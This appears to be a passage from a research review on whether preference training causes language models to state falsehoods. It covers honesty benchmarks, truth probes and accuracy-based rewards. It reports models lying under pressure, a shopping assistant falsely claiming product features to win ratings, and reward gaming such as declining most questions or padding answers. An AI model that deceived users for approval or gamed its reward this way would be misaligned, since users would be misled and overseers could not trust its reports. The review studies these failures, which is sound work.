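Semantic entropy measures whether a model has a settled answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "the Indian Ocean" and "It's in the Indian Ocean" count as one. The entropy is then

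−Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers name the Pacific, the entropy is 0. If nine name one ocean and one another, it is 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, where 50% is chance. For ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different, the figure was 69%. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails, as when the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers.

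Farquhar and colleagues say the method detects only arbitrary errors. It misses misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats every time, and falsehoods it states to gain a reward. If training has made agreement nearly certain, all ten answers will name the Pacific and the entropy will be zero.

The measure is more useful when researchers compare answers to a neutral question with answers to a prompt in which the user mentions the Pacific. If the answers vary without the remark and settle on the Pacific with it, the model probably had no firm belief and used the remark as evidence. If they are consistently right without the remark and consistently wrong with it, ignorance is a poor explanation. Approval-seeking and coherence-seeking both remain possible, so researchers still need the neutral source.

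#### The effect of the question format

Every estimate of what a model believes depends on how researchers ask. On a multiple-choice question, a model may have memorised that the answer is D without connecting the letter to the text. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues swapped the correct option's letter with that of each wrong option, then did the same with the texts. They kept a question only if the model chose the correct text after each of the six swaps.

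The belief estimates behind the Bullshit Index allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the prompt gave no basis for either. Pretrained models often can't follow a chat format, but a researcher who changes the format between versions of a model may mistake the effect of the format for an effect of training.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, which are treated as its beliefs. Ren and colleagues collected about 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to make a false statement. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. A belief that conflicts with the facts counts against accuracy, and a statement under pressure that conflicts with the belief counts as a lie.

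Among ten leading models in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of scenarios (27%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63%). Developers have since replaced these models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public test on 12 models and found that GPT-5 scored high on honesty.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive replies don't lower it, and a model that refused every request would score 100%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question, or shown no consistent belief, in at least 27% of them.

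MASK separates lies from ignorance, but not approval-seeking from coherence-seeking. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of scenario. In some, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or stand by one it stated earlier, so the false answer also fits the text. In others, the model is encouraged in its instructions to mislead someone, and it may just be following them. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model comes to believe a false document.

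#### Errors by the judge

When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict matched theirs 86.4% of the time. Small errors add up when a verdict depends on several judgements. A judge that is right 96.4% of the time on each of four independent steps gets all four right only 86.4% of the time. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports similar compounding in a rebuilt version of MASK's procedure, used to assess replies from a small model. On factual scenarios, the procedure scored 0.78 on a measure that combines missed lies with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The same detector reached 0.98 when asked for a single overall score.

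Some disagreements are about what counts as asserting a claim. If a user's draft says that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter and the model continues the draft, one judge may decide that the model has asserted the claim and another that it has taken no position. *Just Ask Jev* traced 11 of its detector's 13 false alarms on such drafts to this question.

#### Falsehoods outside the tested claim

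MASK checks one claim per scenario, so it can miss a lie about something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a scenario about rodents in a church, where the only claim tested is that the staff know about them. When the researchers read replies themselves, they often agreed with a separate judge that looked for any deception, rather than with MASK's label.

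True but misleading statements are even harder to measure. MASK excludes them by design, counting only explicit falsehoods. Judges can look for misleading omissions, but in Liang and colleagues' human studies, people barely agreed on which replies contained them.

A test can avoid this judgement by measuring what the reader ends up believing. Researchers could give the reply to someone who has seen nothing else, then ask which ocean the trench is in or which vacuum cleaner has the filter. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they scored the customer's purchase. Every test in the battery could include such a measure, but researchers would need to find readers who don't already know the answer.

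### Reading truth from activations

Probes can estimate a model's beliefs without relying on its output. Researchers usually train them on the model's activations for statements labelled true or false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that classified unambiguous statements as true or false with 94% accuracy, using one layer of Llama-3-8B. If a probe rates "the Indian Ocean" as true while the model writes "the Pacific", the model probably had the right information.

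It is hard to know what a probe has learned. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that use only the wording of a sentence. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly judged 97% of Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifiers judged 49% correctly, so the probes had clearly learned something more general than a pattern of words. But when researchers trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% for one with 70 billion. The smaller model's probe was almost always wrong, which suggests that it had learned which order of numbers went with "true".

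Negation can cause the same reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards in a model's early layers but worked well in the middle layers. Researchers need to check that a probe that accepts "The Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean" also rejects "The Java Trench is not in the Indian Ocean".

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones at least 92% of the time in a chat format. But the researchers warn that probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, a problem that matters more for this diagnosis. Suppose a magazine article in the prompt places the trench in the Pacific, and the probe then rates "the Pacific" as true. The article may have changed what the model holds true, or the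 probe may be measuring how well the statement fits the article.

A probe reading is therefore most informative when it conflicts with the prompt. Even then, it shows only that the model had the answer, not whether approval or coherence kept the model from giving it.

### Before and after preference training

Chen and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, in the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. To measure a head's influence, they gave the model a prompt that asserted a wrong answer, replaced the head's output with its output from the same prompt without the assertion, and recorded how far the model returned to the correct answer. Heads in earlier layers carried the asserted answer, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer the model gave.

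Most of the same heads performed this function in both the pretrained and chat models, so later training did not create the mechanism. The retrieval heads were almost unchanged. The ten heads that carried the assertion most strongly in the chat model had more than twice the effect there that they had in the pretrained model (0.116 against 0.051, where 1 would fully restore the correct answer). Choosing heads for their strength in the chat model exaggerates the difference, but the average trend across the earlier heads was also upward, with a slope of 1.33.

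Training therefore seems to have left the model's access to facts intact while making it more influenced by claims in the prompt. Approval-seeking would produce this result, but the experiment can't establish that it was the cause. The comparison used the unattributed sentence "The answer is (B)" because "I" has no fixed referent for a pretrained model. In the chat version, this sentence is part of the user's message, so the model could be deferring to the user or to the text.

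The comparison also covers every kind of training after pretraining. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that the difference between the Meta models it compares includes instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes as well as RLHF. Meta hasn't released the versions in between.

OLMo 2 is more useful here because its developers released versions of the model from each stage of training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well the 7-billion-parameter model recalled information from its prompt. The model failed on 194 of 400 items after pretraining, 58 after supervised training, 49 after preference training and 48 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Nearly all of the improvement came before any preference training, which a comparison of only the first and last versions would not have shown.

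The same study followed a related model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Recall fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe's ability to read the right answer from the model's activations showed no clear trend. A model rewarded for programming can therefore give fewer right answers with no detectable loss of information. So if the gap between what a probe can read and what the model outputs grows during training, that alone is not evidence of approval-seeking.

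### How much of the design researchers have run

No published study appears to have run all six tests. The table shows how far the closest ones go.

| Study | Checks the neutral answer | Pressure from the user | Same falsehood from another source | Credit for abstaining | Separates preference training from other stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Yes | False belief | Yes | No | No |
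| Blank and colleagues | Yes | Challenge to a correct answer | No | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | False belief or challenge | No | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | A wish for a product feature | No | No | Yes |

The first two studies also kept models from abstaining. Shapira and colleagues told models to return only an option's letter, and Blank and colleagues demanded a single decisive answer. A model that would have said it was unsure had to choose, and may have chosen the user's answer only because it was the one suggestion available. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each stage of Tülu 3's training, but not how it changed when a user or a document supplied a false answer.

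Researchers could combine these parts by giving each released version of OLMo 2 the prompts used by Shapira and colleagues, with "I don't know" as an extra option and a set of questions that every version answers correctly. The cleanest comparison would be between the supervised and preference-trained versions, because they share a chat format. The pretrained version would need differently worded prompts, and its results would be harder to interpret.

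## Rewarding accuracy directly, and what that shows about the cause

If a reward for pleasing people causes factual errors, replacing it with a reward for accuracy should remove some of them. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and each attempt can test this explanation if the rest of the training stays the same. The results are hard to interpret because the new reward can also reduce errors that the old one did not cause. For example, if a model never learned where the Java Trench is, a reward for accuracy can train it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, even if the old reward did not cause the guessing.

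### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A biography has no answer key, as a quiz does, so developers automate the fact-checking. A language model splits the answer into short claims, a search engine finds relevant text for each one, and a language model decides whether that text supports the claim. The simplest reward is the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with nine supported claims out of ten earns 0.9.

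Strict rewards that penalise unsupported content but not missing content can give a perfect score to an answer that makes one safe claim. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that such rewards sharply shortened one model's answers early in training. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that copying sources from the prompt satisfied rewards for agreement with those sources, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere.

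A claim can be supported by a source document and still be false. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of an answer saying that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication, but Orwell wrote the novel in 1948. The researchers had annotators label separately whether each sentence matched the documents and whether it was correct, then trained a reward model to make both judgements in turn. This model identified incorrect sentences only slightly better than one trained on correctness labels alone (an F1 score of 0.34 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect).

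*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* replaces the share of supported claims with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. This favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims earns the reward 35% of the time and one with thirty claims only 4% of the time. The method relies on a KL penalty to preserve the original model's good answers.

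### FLAME and the two sources of error

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, ran an early test with Llama 2 70B. They first built a conventional assistant by training the model on 3,200 human-written answers and then applying DPO to pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness. The model itself ranked the answers, so the approval was simulated.

They then made two changes, both only for requests that called for facts. They replaced the human-written examples with answers from the pretrained model, and they added preference pairs that ranked the answer with the larger supported share as better. The table shows the effect of each change on biographies. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to the conventional assistant's on general requests.

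| Training | Supported share | Correct and wrong claims per biography | Preferred to the conventional assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 44.7% | 21.1 and 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human examples, helpfulness pairs (conventional) | 42.3% | 24.6 and 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Human examples, factuality pairs | 47.1% | 19.8 and 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Human examples, both kinds of pair | 44.9% | 23.7 and 30.3 | 51.7% |
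| Model's own examples, helpfulness pairs | 46.3% | 24.0 and 28.7 | 50.4% |
| Model's own examples, both kinds of pair (FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 and 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on helpfulness added about eight wrong claims and three or four correct ones to each biography. Training on factuality alone removed errors and made the assistant more helpful, though less so than training on helpfulness did. An assistant trained on both kinds of pair was more accurate than the conventional one and about as helpful.

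The helpfulness pairs were only part of the cause. Adding the factuality pairs raised the conventional assistant's supported share by 2.6 points, and changing only the examples raised it by 4.0. The effect of helpfulness training also depended on the questions. On a second set of factual requests, it raised the supported share from 38.6% to 41.6%, although the number of wrong claims rose there too.

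A pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model found that training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it less accurate. Lin and colleagues gave the pretrained model access to retrieved documents, which raised the supported share of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then used DPO to train a model without documents to prefer these biographies to ones written from memory. Its supported share fell to 23.5%. The preferred biographies contained facts that the model did not know, so it apparently learned to guess, as in the earlier experiments with unfamiliar examples. When both biographies in each pair came from the model's own memory, training it to prefer the more accurate one raised the share to 41.6%.

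### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. They sped up the claim checker from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it practical to score fresh answers throughout training. For answers in the required format, the reward was

S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · R

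where R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 9/11, or 0.82, on the first term. One with 27 out of 30 scores 27/31, or 0.87, although both are 90% accurate. The longer answer also scores higher than one with six claims that are all supported, which scores 0.86. Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the current score. For the answer with ten claims, adding one with an 85% chance would raise the expected score but lower the expected accuracy.

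Chen and colleagues compared different weights on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers were better than the original's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
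| First term and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest share of supported statements also produced the least popular answers, because those answers included more true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

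The relevance term is a form of simulated approval. Including it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but made the answers much more useful, according to the judge, so a reward can include approval without losing most of the gain in accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how many of the original model's errors approval had caused, because Chen and colleagues did not train a version on approval alone. Also, nearly half of the 23.1-point improvement came from the supervised training on accurate answers that preceded reward optimisation.

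### Five methods tested again

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods and reported in October 2026 that none reproduced in full. The five were FLAME, the method of Chen and colleagues, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, while KnowRL and FAITH use questions with short known answers.

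Researchers repeated FLAME with a 70-billion-parameter model. The FLAME-trained model was again more accurate than the conventional assistant on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. A judge model preferred its replies to the conventional assistant's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study. The researchers could not say what caused the difference because they had to replace both the original reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and the original judge, which OpenAI had retired.

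KnowRL's published gain in accuracy depended on excluding the questions that the model declined to answer. Its correctness reward gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. On 500 short factual questions, training raised the reported accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the share of questions declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

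Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same questions.

| Method | Correct on TruthfulQA | Correct on SimpleQA | Declined on SimpleQA | Claims per biography | Supported share in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.6% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
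| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 23.1% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method was significantly better than the original model overall. Chen and colleagues' method had a small but significant advantage on biographies when scored by a measure that combines accuracy with detail and ignores irrelevant claims. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims in biographies only because it usually replied with a few words.

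Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over accuracy and relevance. They found supported claims that did not address the request in 36% of the biographies written with Chen and colleagues' method, and answers with more of these claims earned a higher reward. This shows that the reward favours such padding, but not that it made the model pad more, since the rate was at least as high for the other methods that produced long biographies.

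Much of the damage also happened before reinforcement learning began. FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to 3 during supervised training on short answers, then stayed at 3. TruthfulQA accuracy had already fallen to 16.5% for FAITH and 23.6% for the method of Chen and colleagues at that stage. The rewards therefore did not cause these losses, which reinforcement learning then failed to repair.

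The comparison used one model with 8 billion parameters, did one training run per method, and adjusted only small sets of added weights. Several methods were used with much less training than in the original papers. The method of Chen and colleagues ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and its average reward barely rose, from 0.70 to 0.72. This test is too weak to overturn the original 23-point gain.

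The measurements are uncertain too. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered the share of claims rated as supported by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and changed their ranking. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic checker was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Some accurate claims therefore count as errors, both in these tests and in training that uses a similar checker to provide the reward.

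### Rewarding abstention and calibrated confidence

Other researchers have changed the reward for expressing doubt. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward that also gave −1 for "I don't know". The two rewards differed only in the score for abstaining, so comparing them tests the guessing incentive described earlier.

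The training algorithm samples several replies to each question and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The control reward gives wrong answers and "I don't know" the same score, so the model learns nothing when the sample contains only those two kinds of reply. If even one reply is correct, the "I don't know" replies score below average and become less likely. The three-way reward scores "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer, so it becomes more likely on questions that the model never gets right.

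The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The model declined the remaining questions.

| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
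| Abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, changing the score for "I don't know" cut wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5% and correct answers by about six percentage points. This is further evidence that a model can learn to guess without any reward for approval. The RLHF version still declined about a fifth of the questions without documents, while the control model declined none. RLHF made the model less accurate without documents and more accurate with them, but this result comes from one training run, and different preference data might have had a different effect.

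The score for abstaining, a, sets how confident a model should be before it answers. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2, which is 25% for a = −0.5, 50% for a = 0 and 75% for a = 0.5. On one of the question sets, the share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8% across these settings, while the share of questions the model declined rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%.

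A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The best strategy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and to report its probability accurately. With p = 30%, accurate confidence earns 0.09 on average, while claiming to be certain earns −0.4.

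Some other penalties for miscalibration would reward deliberate errors. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average. That is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a penalty that never exceeds 1.

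They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, and compared this reward with one for correctness alone. On the type of question used in training, accuracy was 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with the correctness reward, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points instead of 37. The model trained with this reward gave higher confidence to a correct answer than to a wrong one 69% of the time, so it did not achieve the small gap by always stating 62% confidence.

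On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points for the pretrained model, 46 after training for correctness and 21 with the new reward. Rewarding correctness can therefore worsen overconfidence even when no human raters are involved. The new reward mostly led the model to warn users about errors rather than avoid them, since the model was still wrong about as often on the questions it had trained on.

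### Ratings after the outcome

The shopping experiment described earlier tests approval itself more closely. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked, because the simulated customer rated it before finding out. Liang and colleagues repeated the training with one change. The customer rated the assistant only after making a decision and seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the new television had the required 8K resolution.

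The assistant can influence the customer's expectations but not the contents of the product list. A false promise increases the reward when the customer rates the assistant immediately, because it raises expectations, but reduces the reward when the customer rates it later, because it leads to a disappointing purchase. Liang and colleagues call training on later ratings reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

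Half of the 200 participants in the study described earlier used each assistant. Utility is the same purchase score as before, ranging from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the best purchase.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
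| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings would hardly have distinguished the two assistants. Both assistants had the same product lists and were trained on customer satisfaction, and only the timing of the ratings differed. This is good evidence that uninformed approval caused many of the false claims. It also suggests that training on approval can be compatible with accuracy if the people giving it know how things turned out.

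The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. Training on immediate ratings had lowered the average benchmark score for avoiding invented content from 44% to 43%, whereas training on later ratings raised it to 50%. Agreement with users changed little.

For the many factual errors that never come to light, delaying the rating would not help unless the rater also checked the facts.

### When a correction moves the problem

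Developers can also keep the helpfulness reward and remove one of its known faults. The penalty for agreement and the linear correction of reward models, both described earlier, work this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one bias can strengthen another.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong open reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and agreement with users did not change significantly.

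Hedging makes replies longer, and reward models often give it lower scores anyway, so a length penalty further discourages it. That could explain why confidence rose, but it is less clear why accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues attribute both changes to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, but shorter replies might also leave the model fewer tokens in which to work out an answer.

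They also ran the same training without the penalty. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so optimising this reward model caused a measurable loss of truthfulness on that test only when they added the penalty. They repeated each condition four times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers cannot use any score from such a test to tell a real repair from a shifted bias or an overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every answer. A correction's effect depends on what the policy writes after optimisation, and two policies with different starting points can respond differently to the same correction. The researchers recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and then measuring its length, confidence and sycophancy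 as well as its accuracy. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

### What a failed correction shows

If errors remain after developers correct a reward, the original reward may not have caused them. But they could also remain because the correction was itself flawed, as with KnowRL's high score for declining. The new training may also have been too brief to have much effect, which is likely in the shortened rerun of the method by Chen and colleagues. Developers can check for this by measuring how much the new reward rose.

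The original reward could also have taught the model to sound certain, and a later reward for accuracy might not undo that habit, especially if a KL penalty keeps the model close to its overconfident starting point. A more informative experiment would start from the model before preference training and train a separate copy with each reward.

Successful correction is similarly weak evidence about whether rewarding approval caused the model to guess. Wei and colleagues greatly reduced wrong answers by changing the score for abstaining, but many of those answers were to questions the model could not answer correctly. With the new reward, the model stopped guessing on these questions but still could not answer them.

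Before changing the reward, researchers could check which errors disappear when the question is asked neutrally. Suppose a model names the right ocean when asked neutrally but agrees with a user who wrongly says it is the Pacific. If the model keeps its correct answer when the user disagrees after training with a reward for accuracy, it did not need new knowledge. The old reward would then be a plausible cause, although the new one could also have suppressed a habit from pretraining. A copy trained with neither reward would help separate these explanations, because a habit from pretraining should appear in that copy too.
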